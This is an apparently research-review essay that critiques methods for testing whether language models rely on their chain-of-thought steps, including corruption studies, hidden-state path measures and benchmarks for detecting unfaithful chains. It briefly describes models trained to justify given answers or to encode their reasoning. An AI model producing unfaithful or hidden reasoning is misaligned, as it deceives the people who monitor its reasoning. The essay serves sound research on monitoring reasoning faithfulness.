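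These correlations don't show whether a model relies on its steps, because nobody altered a step. Hard and easy problems also lead to different text, which can change the path by itself. In the programming chains, sentences in which the model switched strategy or expressed uncertainty were associated with the corrected result in most of the reasoning models. Gjølbye and colleagues treat this association as descriptive, not causal, because they took both measurements from the same chains.

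### Does the path encode logic?

Zhou and colleagues, who found that hidden states cluster by topic while the changes between steps reflect logical form, conclude that logic controls the path. Their texts were 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, which GPT-5 wrote in versions covering 20 topics and four languages. Several models then read the texts, and the team averaged the final-layer hidden states within each step to get one point per step. The table shows how similar the paths were for Qwen3-0.6B:

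| What the texts have in common | Position | Change between steps | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logical form, with steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The design separates an argument's logic well from its topic but poorly from the form of its sentences. All versions of an argument come from one template, so the third step might be a long "if... then" sentence in every version and the fourth a short conclusion. Sentence length affects the path directly, because an average over many tokens usually varies less than an average over a few. Shuffling the steps doesn't rule out an effect of sentence form, because it disrupts the order of the forms along with the logic. A better control would keep the length and grammar of each step but change which conclusions follow.

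The results were similar in six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues take this as a hint of a universal law, but we would also expect similar results if the pattern came from the texts, which were the same for every model. They limit their claim to how models read an argument, and don't relate the paths to how models generate text or whether they answer correctly. The study therefore doesn't show that a model's own steps control its answer.

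Work on curvature in ordinary text gives another reason for caution. Hosseini and colleagues measured the angle between successive moves of the hidden state in Gemma-2-27B. Paths were straighter in the middle layers than in the first layer, but this straightening was much weaker when the team shuffled the tokens. Straighter paths were associated with better predictions in a task where the model had to learn from context which words could follow each other. But in question-and-answer tasks with worked examples, straightening was not associated with whether the model answered correctly.

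A straighter path may therefore often mean that the text is easy to predict. An error such as "16-3-4=11" is hard to predict, so it could bend the path whether or not the model uses the 11 to calculate its answer.

### Crystals, liquids and a universal zigzag

Anderson (2026) claims in *The Geometry of Thought* that larger models reason along differently shaped paths in different fields. The study covers more than 25,000 chains of thought from two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the larger model, legal reasoning supposedly "crystallizes", science and mathematics stay "liquid", and code forms a "lattice" of separate strategies.

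The main evidence for crystallization is that the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in hidden states on legal problems fell from 501 to 274. But Anderson calculated this number from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it measures how the models represent the questions rather than how they reason. The evidence for separate strategies in code is how well the hidden states cluster, and it also comes from the last token of the prompt.

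The number of dimensions also depends on the number of problems. The mathematics dataset has 7,473 problems, while the code dataset has only 164, so its hidden states can't vary in more than 163 dimensions. The hidden states for legal problems in the smaller model and for mathematics problems in both models have exactly 501 dimensions, which looks more like a software limit than a fact about the models. Anderson acknowledges that differences between the datasets may explain part of the results.

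Alignment, which does use the chain, measures how closely the straight lines from start to end point the same way for different problems. For legal problems, it rose from 0.72 to 0.94. The increase may reflect how the chains end, because Anderson stopped them after 512 tokens. If the larger model finished within the limit more often, more of its chains would end on the same kind of token, which would raise alignment without any change in the reasoning.

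Anderson also reports a "universal oscillatory signature". The average cosine between successive moves was about -0.4 in every field and both models, so on average each move partly reversed the one before. Anderson suggests that this happens because the two main parts of each layer, attention and the feedforward network, pull in opposite directions. However, both parts act within each layer, whereas the cosine compares moves between tokens.

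A simpler explanation is that neighbouring hidden states have little in common. If the states are independent points around a mean, the path tends to move out to a distant point and then back. If each point has variance $\sigma^2$, the average product of two successive moves is $-\sigma^2$ and the average squared length of a move is $2\sigma^2$, so the cosine is about -0.5. If neighbouring points have a correlation of $\rho$, points two apart have a correlation of $\rho^2$, and so on, the cosine is about $-(1-\rho)/2$. A correlation of 0.2 then gives -0.4. The zigzag may therefore only show that successive tokens differ, as they do in any text. A tester could check this by shuffling the recorded states of each chain and recalculating the cosine, since only the difference between the original and shuffled values depends on the order of the states.

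### A different path with the same score

Two chains of the same length can have equal directness even if their paths aren't similar. The path from (0, 0) to (-3, 0) and then to (-3, -4) has the same directness, turning angle and Menger curvature as the earlier example, but it goes in the opposite direction. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a whole path doesn't change any of the three measures.

In a long chain, directness can also stay almost the same when a large change affects only part of the path. In a random walk of 100 moves of length 1, the distance from start to end is about 10, so directness is about 0.100. If an alteration halfway through shifts every later state by 5 in an unrelated direction, half of the states move five times the normal distance between neighbouring states. But the straight-line distance grows only to about 11.2, and the path length grows only to about 104.1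 because the moves between the later states are unchanged. Directness therefore rises only to about 0.107.

Based on stable directness, Ye and colleagues suggest that corrupting a step can change the output without altering the underlying computational path. A stable score can't establish this because it doesn't show whether the clean and altered paths stayed close together. Directness can also change just because the chain ends on a full stop instead of a number, since the straight-line distance depends on only two hidden states.

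### Comparing the two paths token by token

A better test measures the distance between the clean and altered paths at each token. For this, the two chains must have the same number of tokens and the same text after the altered step. In the egg problem, the tester could use these three chains:

- **Clean:** "16-3-4=9. She sells these at \$2 each, so she makes \$"
- **Altered:** "16-3-4=8. She sells these at \$2 each, so she makes \$"
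- **Paraphrased:** "16-4-3=9. She sells these at \$2 each, so she makes \$"

The altered value is again 8 rather than 11, to keep the tokens lined up. The paraphrase swaps the two subtractions, which keeps the meaning and length the same. The shared ending contains neither 9 nor 18, so the model can't copy the original value or the original answer from it.

If $h_t$ and $h'_t$ are the hidden states at token $t$ in the clean and edited runs, the distance between the paths is

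$$\delta_t = \frac{\|h'_t - h_t\|}{r_t},$$

where $r_t$ is the average distance at that token between clean runs of different problems written in the same template. Dividing by $r_t$ makes layers with large and small hidden states easier to compare. As with RSA, the tokens before the edit only serve to check the software: $\delta_t$ must be 0 there, apart from rounding.

The results at a middle layer might look like this:

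| Edit | At "sells" | At "each" | At the last "\$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Altered | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Here the changed value has little effect until the model has to produce the answer. Averaging over the whole ending would hide most of this pattern. With longer chains, the same measurement can show whether the effect of an early step fades, persists or returns when a later calculation uses the number.

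The paraphrase is the baseline, as in the earlier tests. Pandey and colleagues make a similar comparison across layers, using the cosine similarity between a prompt and a slightly reworded version. A chain with an irrelevant number changed is a useful second baseline.

The tester should repeat the measurement at several layers. As with RSA, a difference in the last layers may add nothing to what the answer already shows, so a difference that exceeds the baselines in the middle layers is more informative. The tester should again compute confidence intervals by resampling problems, not tokens.

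Distance alone doesn't show what the difference means, because the model might have moved towards an answer of 16 or begun to correct the error. The donor run from the patching example, where 15 eggs leave 8, can help to distinguish these. If $g_t$ is the hidden state in that run, the tester can calculate how far the altered path has moved towards it:

$$p_t = \frac{(h'_t - h_t)\cdot(g_t - h_t)}{\|g_t - h_t\|^2}$$

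A value near 0 means the altered path hasn't moved in that direction, and a value near 1 means it has moved all the way. If the model follows the written 8, $p_t$ should have risen well above its value for the paraphrase by the time the chain reaches the last "\$". It may still be below 1, because the two questions differ in the number of eggs. If $\delta_t$ is large but $p_t$ is close to 0, the altered step has changed the hidden states without moving them towards the result that follows from it.

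If the model writes its own continuation, this comparison works only up to the first token that differs between the two texts. After that, the paths would separate even if the model were doing the same calculation in different words.

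## A combined test on three small models, examined

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues applied four measures (NLDD, RSA, directness and probes) to the same chains, so their study is useful for checking whether the measures agree. They report several dissociations, where one measure changes and another doesn't, and draw strong conclusions from them. Most of these conclusions are doubtful, largely because of how the team altered the chains.

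### Three tasks and one corrupted step

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model built for programming, and Gemma-2-9B, chosen because it compresses its logits. Each model received 100 problems from each of three tasks:

| Task | Question | Clean step | Corrupted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-n | Which bracket has to close next? | "Seen '{', stack depth is 2." | "Seen '{', stack depth is 1." |
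| PrOntoQA | Does someone belong to a certain made-up category? | "Every wumpus is a zumpus." | "No wumpus is a zumpus." |
| GSM8K | What is the result of the calculation? | "She has 15 × 2 = 30 eggs." | "She has 15 × 2 = 32 eggs." |

In Dyck-n, the stack depth is the number of brackets still open.

At each position in the chain, the team corrupted one step, deleted all later steps and compared the resulting logit margin with the margin after the full clean chain. They kept a corrupted step only if its length was within two tokens of the original's and the model didn't assign it a much lower probability. They took the hidden states from the middle layer at the last token of each step.

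The models probably didn't write these chains. They could output at most 30 tokens on GSM8K and 10 on the other tasks, which is too few for chains of up to 8, 12 or 16 steps. The chain for the egg problem follows the worked solution supplied with GSM8K almost word for word. All three models scored 100% on GSM8K, whereas Mehrafarin and Konstas measured 85% for Llama 3.1 8B with a chain. However, keeping only the problems that a model gets right would also produce 100%. If the models read finished chains and wrote only the answer, the study measures how they use reasoning that someone else supplied.

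### The results and three readings of them

| Task | Model | Accuracy | NLDD (95% interval) | RSA | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-n | Llama | 64.4% | 0.6 (-0.2 to 2.1) | 0.44 | 74.9% |
| Dyck-n | DeepSeek | 47.2% | 8.0 (5.9 to 9.4) | 0.48 | 81.1% |
| Dyck-n | Gemma | 0.0% | 12.4 (9.8 to 14.6) | 0.42 | 82.0% |
| PrOntoQA | Llama | 100.0% | 20.6 (18.5 to 23.1) | 0.23 | 91.8% |
| PrOntoQA | DeepSeek | 100.0% | 84.3 (82.0 to 85.7) | 0.18 | 91.7% |
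| PrOntoQA | Gemma | 99.0% | -52.5 (-58.0 to -46.5) | 0.25 | 91.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama | 100.0% | 96.7 (69.4 to 122.3) | 0.55 | 71.2% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek | 100.0% | 96.1 (72.2 to 118.7) | 0.56 | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | Gemma | 100.0% | 61.5 (51.5 to 73.6) | 0.57 | 74.2% |

The NLDD scores here are from the appendix. For Dyck-n, the main results table gives 3.0 for Llama and 9.5 for DeepSeek, both outside the appendix's own intervals. The discrepancy matters most for Llama, because its appendix score of 0.6 is indistinguishable from zero given its interval. The running text also swaps the two models' scores on PrOntoQA, so a reader who skips the tables would think Llama depends more on its chain than DeepSeek does. Accuracies of 64.4% and 47.2% can't come from 100 problems scored once each, so they must have a different denominator.

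Ye and colleagues draw three main conclusions:

- **Gemma is "anti-faithful".** It answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, yet corrupting a step increased its margin by about half on average. They infer that Gemma had already computed the answer and that the written steps got in the way.
- **There is a "mapping gap".** On Dyck-n, a probe found task-relevant information in Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, although Gemma got every answer wrong. They infer that a model can represent the structure of a problem without using it.
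- **There is a "reasoning horizon".** Steps beyond 70–85% of the chain have little or negative effect on the answer, so a developer could remove them.

They also classify whole models, placing Llama and DeepSeek in a "faithful regime" and Gemma in an "anti-faithful" one. But Gemma's NLDD is negative on only one task, and on Dyck-n it is the highest of the three models.

### Deleting the later steps also lowers the margin

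The NLDD in this study combines the effect of a false step with the effect of missing steps. Let $m$ be the margin after the full clean chain, $m_k$ the margin after a clean chain that stops at step $k$, and $m'_k$ the margin after a chain that stops at a corrupted step $k$. The loss that NLDD measures is

$$m - m'_k = (m - m_k) + (m_k - m'_k).$$

The first bracket is the loss from cutting the chain, and the second is the loss from the error. The first loss usually shrinks as $k$ increases because less of the chain is missing, and it is zero at the last step.

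Suppose a model barely uses any of its steps' errors, so that each one lowers the margin by only 0.5, and the full clean chain gives a margin of 10:

| Chain stops after | Margin, clean step | Margin, corrupted step | NLDD | Part of NLDD due to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 of 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 95 | 5 |
| Step 4 of 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 75 | 5 |
| Step 6 of 8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 35 | 5 |
| Step 8 of 8 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 5 | 5 |

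NLDD falls from 95 to 5 entirely because of the cuts. The errors have the same small effect everywhere, so the fall does not show that the steps lose influence.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a low score may mean either that the model relies weakly on the step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient. They suggest replacing the step instead of truncating the chain. High scores are also ambiguous, because a model that ignores the error can still lose its margin when the remaining steps are removed.

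The missing text matters particularly when it contains the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this by corrupting one third of a chain at a time and keeping the rest. The chains were worked GSM8K solutions that ended with a line such as "The answer is 18." Qwen 2.5-3B was right 97% of the time with the intact chain and 6% of the time with no chain. It scored 98% when the first third was corrupted, 97% when the middle third was, and 21% when the last third was.

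The model mostly copied the stated answer, so the large drop in accuracy from corrupting the last third doesn't show that the model does its important computation there. The drop was 76 percentage points with the answer line included, but only 4 when Garcia removed that line and kept all the other steps. In another experiment, the same model was right 95% of the time when wrong steps led up to a correct answer line, but only 40% of the time when correct steps led up to a wrong one.

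Larger models followed a wrong answer line less often. Models with about 7 billion parameters did so nearly every time, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model in 1%. An 8-billion-parameter model in Garcia's experiments did so in about 65% of cases. Ye and colleagues tested models with 6.7, 8 and 9 billion parameters, so the tendency may well have affected their results too.

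Their design has a similar problem. In the egg problem, the full clean chain includes "9 × 2 = 18", but a chain that stops at a corrupted first step doesn't. NLDD therefore compares a text that contains the answer with one that doesn't. The very high scores on GSM8K could mostly reflect this difference. The scores are much lower on Dyck-n, where the chain lists brackets without naming the one that has to close next.

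The position of a cut can matter too. Li and colleagues compared cuts next to a jump in the logit lens's probability for the answer with cuts two steps away. Chains cut just after the jump did better than these controls by 0.137, but chains cut just before it did not (-0.027, $p = 0.60$). A result at one position should therefore be compared with clean cuts at the same position, and preferably at neighbouring ones.

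### Errors that may leave the right answer unchanged

Ye and colleagues intended every corruption to change the expected answer. Their GSM8K example changes it, because a model that follows "15 × 2 = 32" should arrive at a different number, but their examples for the other tasks may not.

In Dyck-n, the next closing bracket depends on the type of the last bracket still open, not on how many are open. After "Seen '['" and "Seen '{'", the next closing bracket must be '}' whether the chain gives the depth as 2 or 1. A model could use every step and still give the same answer when the stated depth changes, so a low NLDD on this task is weak evidence against causal reliance.

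The example from PrOntoQA has a similar weakness. Sam is a zumpus, every zumpus is an impus, every impus is a rompus, and every rompus is a gorpus. The question is whether Sam is a wumpus. The chain follows the rules as far as "gorpus" and concludes that Sam is not a wumpus, so the answer is "False". Changing one step to "No impus is a rompus" still gives no reason to think that Sam is a wumpus, so the right answer remains "False". A negative statement just before the answer might even make "False" more likely.

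This could explain Gemma's negative score without any hidden, precomputed answer. Gemma's average NLDD was -22.9 up to step 11 and -120.2 after it. Weighting these two figures by the number of steps gives about -53, close to the overall score of -52.5, so they seem to be averages over the steps in each part of the chain. If they reflect changes in a typical margin, the altered margin was about 1.2 times the clean margin at the earlier steps and 2.2 times at the later ones.

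The team describes late steps as distractions that Gemma has to overcome to produce its precomputed answer. If so, its margin should be lower when more of the chain is present. But a chain that stops at step 14 contains more reasoning than one that stops at step 4, and Gemma's margin was higher for the late stops. At step 16, nothing remains to delete, so the altered chain differs from the clean one only in the corrupted step. A large increase in the margin there would have to come from the negation, which would mean Gemma was responding to the text.

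This explanation isn't certain either, because Llama and DeepSeek were given the same kind of negation and lost margin, though they may have lost more when the later steps were removed. Splitting the results by the correct answer would help. If negation favours "False", Gemma's NLDD should be negative on questions where "False" is correct and positive where "True" is correct. If Gemma computes the answer in advance and the steps interfere, the score should be negative for both. In that case, Gemma should also answer these questions correctly without a chain, which one extra run per question would test.

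The directness results don't settle whether the steps control the model's computation. Ye and colleagues interpret Llama's falling directness along the chain as progressive refinement and Gemma's nearly constant directness as a predetermined path. Directness tends to fall as any wandering path gets longer, so Llama's decline needs no special explanation. Gemma's constant directness is more unusual, but a steady drift in the hidden states would produce it whether or not the steps set its direction.

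### Zero correct answers on brackets

Gemma's 0% accuracy on Dyck-n is too low to be explained only by a failure to solve the task. The example has square, curly and angle brackets, so a model guessing among the three closing brackets would be right about a third of the time. A score of zero suggests a systematic cause, such as a problem with the output format.

Gemma could write at most 10 tokens. If it began with "Based on the steps above, the next closing bracket is", it would have run out of tokens before naming the bracket. It might also have written several closing brackets at once, which some tokenizers merge into one token that doesn't match the expected answer. Or it may have misunderstood the question and consistently named the wrong bracket.

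Garcia's experiments show that small changes in format can greatly affect accuracy. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a neutral-looking placeholder, "Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign before 94 of 100 answers and its accuracy fell to 6%. With a different placeholder, its accuracy was 27%. The same change of placeholder raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 41% to 90%. Someone who saw only the lower scores could easily have concluded that these models couldn't use the reasoning they were given.

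Gemma's NLDD of 12.4 on this task is also puzzling. Ye and colleagues say they calculated NLDD only for problems the model answered correctly after the clean chain, but Gemma's accuracy was 0%, so there are no such problems. Either they didn't apply this rule on Dyck-n, or they used different criteria for a correct answer in calculating accuracy and NLDD.

The sign of the clean margin would show what went wrong. If it is positive, the correct bracket was the most probable next token, so a model that always picks the most probable token would have written it, and the 0% would be a scoring error. If it is negative, Gemma gave another token a higher probability. An NLDD of 12.4 would then mean that the correct bracket, already behind, fell further behind, for example from -4.0 to -4.5, rather than that Gemma lost 12.4% of its lead.

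The 82% probe accuracy also needs a baseline. The hidden states come from the ends of steps that state the depth and type of each bracket, so the probe may only be recovering what the text has just stated. The probe scores also bear little relation to the models' task accuracy. On Dyck-n, the most accurate model has the worst probe score. On PrOntoQA, the three probe scores lie between 91.7% and 91.8%, which suggests that they depend more on the texts or the distribution of labels than on the model. A control task, or the score from always guessing the most common label, would show how much of the 82% reflects Gemma's own computation.

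A model could well represent information in its hidden states that it doesn't use in its output. But this result doesn't show that happening until someone rules out a problem with the format.

### Nine horizons, three in the stated range

Ye and colleagues give these positions for the reasoning horizon, here with the percentage of the chain:

| Task (steps) | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
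| GSM8K (8) | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Dyck-n (12) | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA (16) | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. Two are at the last step, so no steps come after them. The average, 82%, is within the stated range, but the individual values run from 63% to 100%. This spread doesn't support the team's suggestion that the horizon falls at a consistent depth that reflects a general property of chains.

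The GSM8K figures also depend on which step count is right. The table gives eight steps, but the text places the horizon at "step 5 of 6". If the chains have six steps, the GSM8K horizons are at 100%, 83% and 100%, the average over all nine rises to 90%, and only two values remain in the range.

Another problem is that the GSM8K chains differ in length. The chain for the egg problem has two steps, so it can't contribute to the results at step 5 or 6. Those results come from problems with longer chains, which are probably harder. A change in NLDD between step 2 and step 6 may therefore reflect a difference in the problems. Using only chains of the same length would avoid this.

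For Gemma on PrOntoQA, the horizon doesn't match its description. Steps beyond it should have little or negative effect, unlike the steps before it, but the average score before step 11 was already negative.

The advice to remove the last 15–30% of a chain doesn't follow either. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the reported horizon leaves nothing to remove. On GSM8K, the last steps may contain the final calculation. Forcing the models to answer after clean cuts would test this advice directly.

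Later work gives the horizon little support. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, cite it as a discovery, but their experiment doesn't test it. They use the deletion test described above and report an average over positions. On GSM8K, these deletions changed 1.4% of Kimi-K2.5's answers and 92.5% of those from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. A constant horizon would be surprising given such large differences between models, though averages can't rule it out.

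Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They removed one unit of the text at a time, usually a step or a sentence of the question, and measured how the log-probability of every later unit changed. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, how influence varied with position depended on the model and the dataset. This counts against a general horizon, although removing a step is a different test from corrupting it.

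The abstract that Ye and colleagues have in the ICLR 2026 conference listing still gives the range as 70–85%.

### RSA depends on the task more than on the model

The RSA scores differ mainly by task and barely between models: 0.18 to 0.25 on PrOntoQA, 0.42 to 0.48 on Dyck-n, and 0.55 to 0.57 on GSM8K. NLDD varies widely between models, from -52.5 to 84.3 on PrOntoQA alone.

The models' hidden states may in fact respond similarly to an error while their answers respond differently. A simpler explanation is that RSA mainly reflects the text of the chains. Chains for the same task share a template, but templates and corruptions differ across the three tasks. A negated rule may rearrange the distances between problems more than a changed digit does. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could vary the template within one task and check whether RSA changes more between templates than between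 models.

The scores also contradict the team's view that a high RSA is a sign that the model doesn't use its steps. In all three models, GSM8K has both the highest RSA and the highest NLDD, so RSA is highest where the answers respond most to the altered chain. Across the nine combinations, the rank correlation between RSA and NLDD is about +0.33, but it should be negative if the team's view is right.

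There is some evidence on the other side, because on PrOntoQA the models with a higher NLDD have a lower RSA. But three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and the RSA scores differ by only 0.08. The GSM8K scores are in the same order, but their differences are too small to interpret.

Ye and colleagues also report that RSA stays stable across the horizon, because most comparisons gave $p > 0.05$. They describe this as a representational echo without causal force. A non-significant difference isn't evidence of stability, especially with so few steps to compare. Llama and DeepSeek have one step after the horizon on Dyck-n and none on PrOntoQA. Showing stability would require a confidence interval for the change in RSA that excludes any change large enough to matter. Where RSA is measured also matters, because hidden states before the altered step are identical in both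 runs.

### What remains of the findings

Models with almost the same accuracy can respond very differently to the same treatment of their chains. On PrOntoQA, all three models were right at least 99% of the time, but their NLDD intervals were far apart. Accuracy with a chain therefore doesn't show how a model uses it, though the reason for the differences is unclear.

On GSM8K, corrupting a step and deleting the rest removed most of the margin in all three models, so their confidence depended on something in the chain. This fits with Mehrafarin and Konstas's finding that Llama 3.1 8B was only 9% accurate without a chain. The model may have needed the number that was corrupted, the later steps or just the line with the answer.

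### How to run the study again

Garcia proposes three minimum requirements for such studies: a run with only the question, a description of where the chain states the answer, and corruptions at every position. A repeat of this study would also need to match every corrupted chain with a clean one that stops at the same step. For each step $k$, the tester would measure the margin with the clean step, with a relevant error, and with an irrelevant change of the same size. The main score would be the drop in margin from the error, $m_k - m'_k$, minus the drop from the irrelevant change. With 100 problems of 12 steps each, this takes 3,600 short runs per model.

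The model should write the chains itself, with enough tokens to finish. The tester should read some raw answers before calculating anything, and check that the model's written answers agree with the sign of its margins. In a second set of runs, the tester should let the model continue after the altered step.

Each error should lead to a new answer that the tester can predict. On Dyck-n, the tester can change the type of bracket that has to close next, for example from "Seen '{'" to "Seen '['". A model that follows the chain should then answer with a square bracket. On PrOntoQA, the tester can replace a category so that the conclusion changes from true to false or from false to true, with equal numbers of questions in each direction. The tester should measure the margin between the original answer and the predicted one.

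To test for a horizon, the tester could generate chains of 8, 12 and 16 steps and control where the last necessary calculation appears. Suppose a 16-step chain completes all its necessary calculations in the first eight steps and only checks or restates them in the last eight. The steps' influence should disappear around step 12 or 13 if it ends at a fixed proportion of the chain, or around step 8 if it ends once the answer is available. The tester should fix the rule for locating the horizon in advance, then resample whole problems and apply the rule to each resample to get a confidence interval.

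Wei and colleagues' method could show how influence travels between steps. It can remove the first calculation and measure, in a single run, the change in every later step as well as in the answer. A step that looks unimportant for the answer may have a large effect on the line that states the answer. Like other tests that remove one step at a time, the method can miss information that appears twice.

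RSA and the distance between paths should come from these same runs, at several layers and at a shared token after the altered step. The clean cut and the irrelevant change then serve as baselines for every measure, so NLDD and RSA can't differ just because only one of them compares chains of different lengths.

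## Checking the measures on cases where the truth is known

Two measures can agree and both be wrong. For example, if a test cuts the later steps from the altered chains but not from the originals, the missing text can affect both NLDD and RSA, even if the model ignores the error. To find such flaws, testers have to calibrate the measures by applying them to cases where the correct result is known and counting how often they give it.

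Cases where the truth is known are hard to get because, as *SIFT* (2026) notes, nobody can directly observe whether a chain is faithful. Researchers have instead used tasks that a model can't solve without its chain, models edited or trained to have a known reason for their answers, and human labels of individual chains. The tasks give the strongest evidence about causal reliance, and the human labels give the weakest.

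### Tasks that a model can't solve without the chain

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. A random guess at the final arrangement is correct 1 time in 24, or 4.2%. On problems with at least four swaps, the 12 most capable models averaged 4.1% accuracy without written steps, so they needed the chain. The lookup problems with made-up words in the patching experiments are similarly useful because the tester knows which answer should follow from each altered step.

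Xin then replaced the arrangement at one step with a different valid one and let the model continue. Qwen3-14B gave the answer that followed from the altered step in 99.6% of runs. A sound measure should therefore show that this model relies strongly on its chain-of-thought steps when solving these problems.

The same test gave only 18% for Qwen3-0.6B, but that is a poor basis for calibration because the expected result is clear only for a model that does the task well. In 55% of its altered runs, Qwen3-0.6B reached some other wrong arrangement, so it may have used the altered step and then made a mistake.

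Cases where the model is known not to rely on its chain are harder to construct, because a model can rely on its chain even for problems it can often solve without one. Qwen3-14B solved 58% of the two-swap problems without any steps. Yet only about 7 of its 1,800 altered runs failed to follow the alteration, so it must have followed the alteration in nearly all of the 300 two-swap problems.

### Models with a known reason for their answer

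In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, which predates the paper on hints, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made pairs of edited models that should give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they changed Rihanna's profession to researcher in one model and to lawyer in the other. Both models should answer "No", but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only for the first.

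They built such pairs for fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step questions, and tested seven measures on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. A measure's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher, so guessing gives 0.5. The table covers the five measures for chains of thought, averaged over the eight combinations of model and task:

| Measure | Average | Range |
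|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.94 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Filler tokens | 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Early answering | 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.75 |

CC-SHAP compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. The other four measures come from Lanham and colleagues. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, but it beat guessing by a statistically significant margin in only five of the eight combinations.

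The remaining two measures are for explanations written after the answer, and they scored below 0.08. They give only coarse scores, which often tie, and a tie counts as a failure, which helps explain why their results look far worse than guessing.

These results count against using the tests to detect unfaithful chains, but they are weaker evidence about whether the tests measure causal reliance. In the main experiments, the edit was a sentence in the prompt, such as "Rihanna is a researcher", which stayed there throughout the test. The model could answer "No" from that sentence alone, so there was no reason to expect its answer to depend more on the faithful explanation than on the unfaithful one.

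The truth in these cases was also less certain than intended. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by comparing perplexities, since an edited model should assign lower perplexity to its own explanation than to the other version's. On the analogy task, this held for fewer than half the pairs. Both extreme CC-SHAP scores come from that task, so they may reflect failed edits.

Training can produce more extreme cases. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), Liu, Williams-King and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to justify an answer given in the prompt, to write their steps in a code, or to write about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer. They then removed each chain of thought, paraphrased it, or replaced it with one from another task. Each intervention mainly detected the fault it was meant to detect, although the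 signal from paraphrasing sometimes weakened as training continued.

Their necessity score compares the answer's probability with the chain, $p$, and without it, $p_0$:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\log p - \log p_0}{-(\log p + \log p_0)}$$

If $p$ is 0.99 and $p_0$ is 0.90, necessity is 0.83 out of a maximum of 1, although the model hardly needs the chain. The score did detect the models that justified a given answer, but this was an easy case because removing the chain left the answer in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot confirm that the original model's chains are healthy, so they could only measure differences from that model.

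### Human labels of individual chains

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains from four models on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The experts first worked alone, then discussed disagreements and uncertain cases, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded the cases they couldn't agree on. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.81 and 0.97 after these steps, so it overstates how well two people would agree independently.

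The experts saw only the text and looked for signs such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided explanations, so their labels describe whether a chain looks faithful. A model could leave a step out of its chain and still use every step it wrote.

The team compared eleven detection methods by their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags. These are averages over the four subjects for the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on which the team ran every method:

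| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model judges the whole chain | 72 |
| Language model judges each step | 64 |
| Adding mistakes | 52 |
| Answer tracing (uses logits) | 47 |
| Early answering | 45 |
| Random guessing | 40 |
| Paraphrasing | 39 |
| Shuffling the options | 38 |
| Information gain (uses logits) | 38 |
| Removing steps | 37 |
| Perplexity | 37 |

About a third of the chains are unfaithful, so calling every chain unfaithful would score about 50, and only the judges clearly beat that. Shen and colleagues conclude that judges work best and logit-based methods worst, though answer tracing did better here than four of the five methods that alter the chain or the question. The judges also have an advantage unrelated to the model's computation, because they read the same text as the experts and look for similar signs.

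Correctness and faithfulness were only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.29. Of the 790 chains with a correct answer, 185 (23%) were unfaithful, compared with 204 (52%) of the 393 with a wrong answer. The correlation is too weak to show whether a single chain is faithful based on its answer, but it can still distort a comparison of detection methods.

### Why detection fails where models are wrong

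Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, studied this distortion by scoring detection methods separately for correct and wrong answers. They used the human labels from FaithCoT-Bench and measured AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen unfaithful chain higher than a randomly chosen faithful one (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
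|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps, as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Counting steps that don't follow from the text before them | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Counting all steps | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Language model as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Predicting from only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70, better than every method except the judge. A method can therefore look useful on the whole dataset by detecting signs of a wrong answer. When only wrong answers are compared, correctness no longer helps, and no method except the judge was detectably better than chance. Small effects remain possible, since the upper confidence limit for removing steps, with its scores reversed, was about 0.60.

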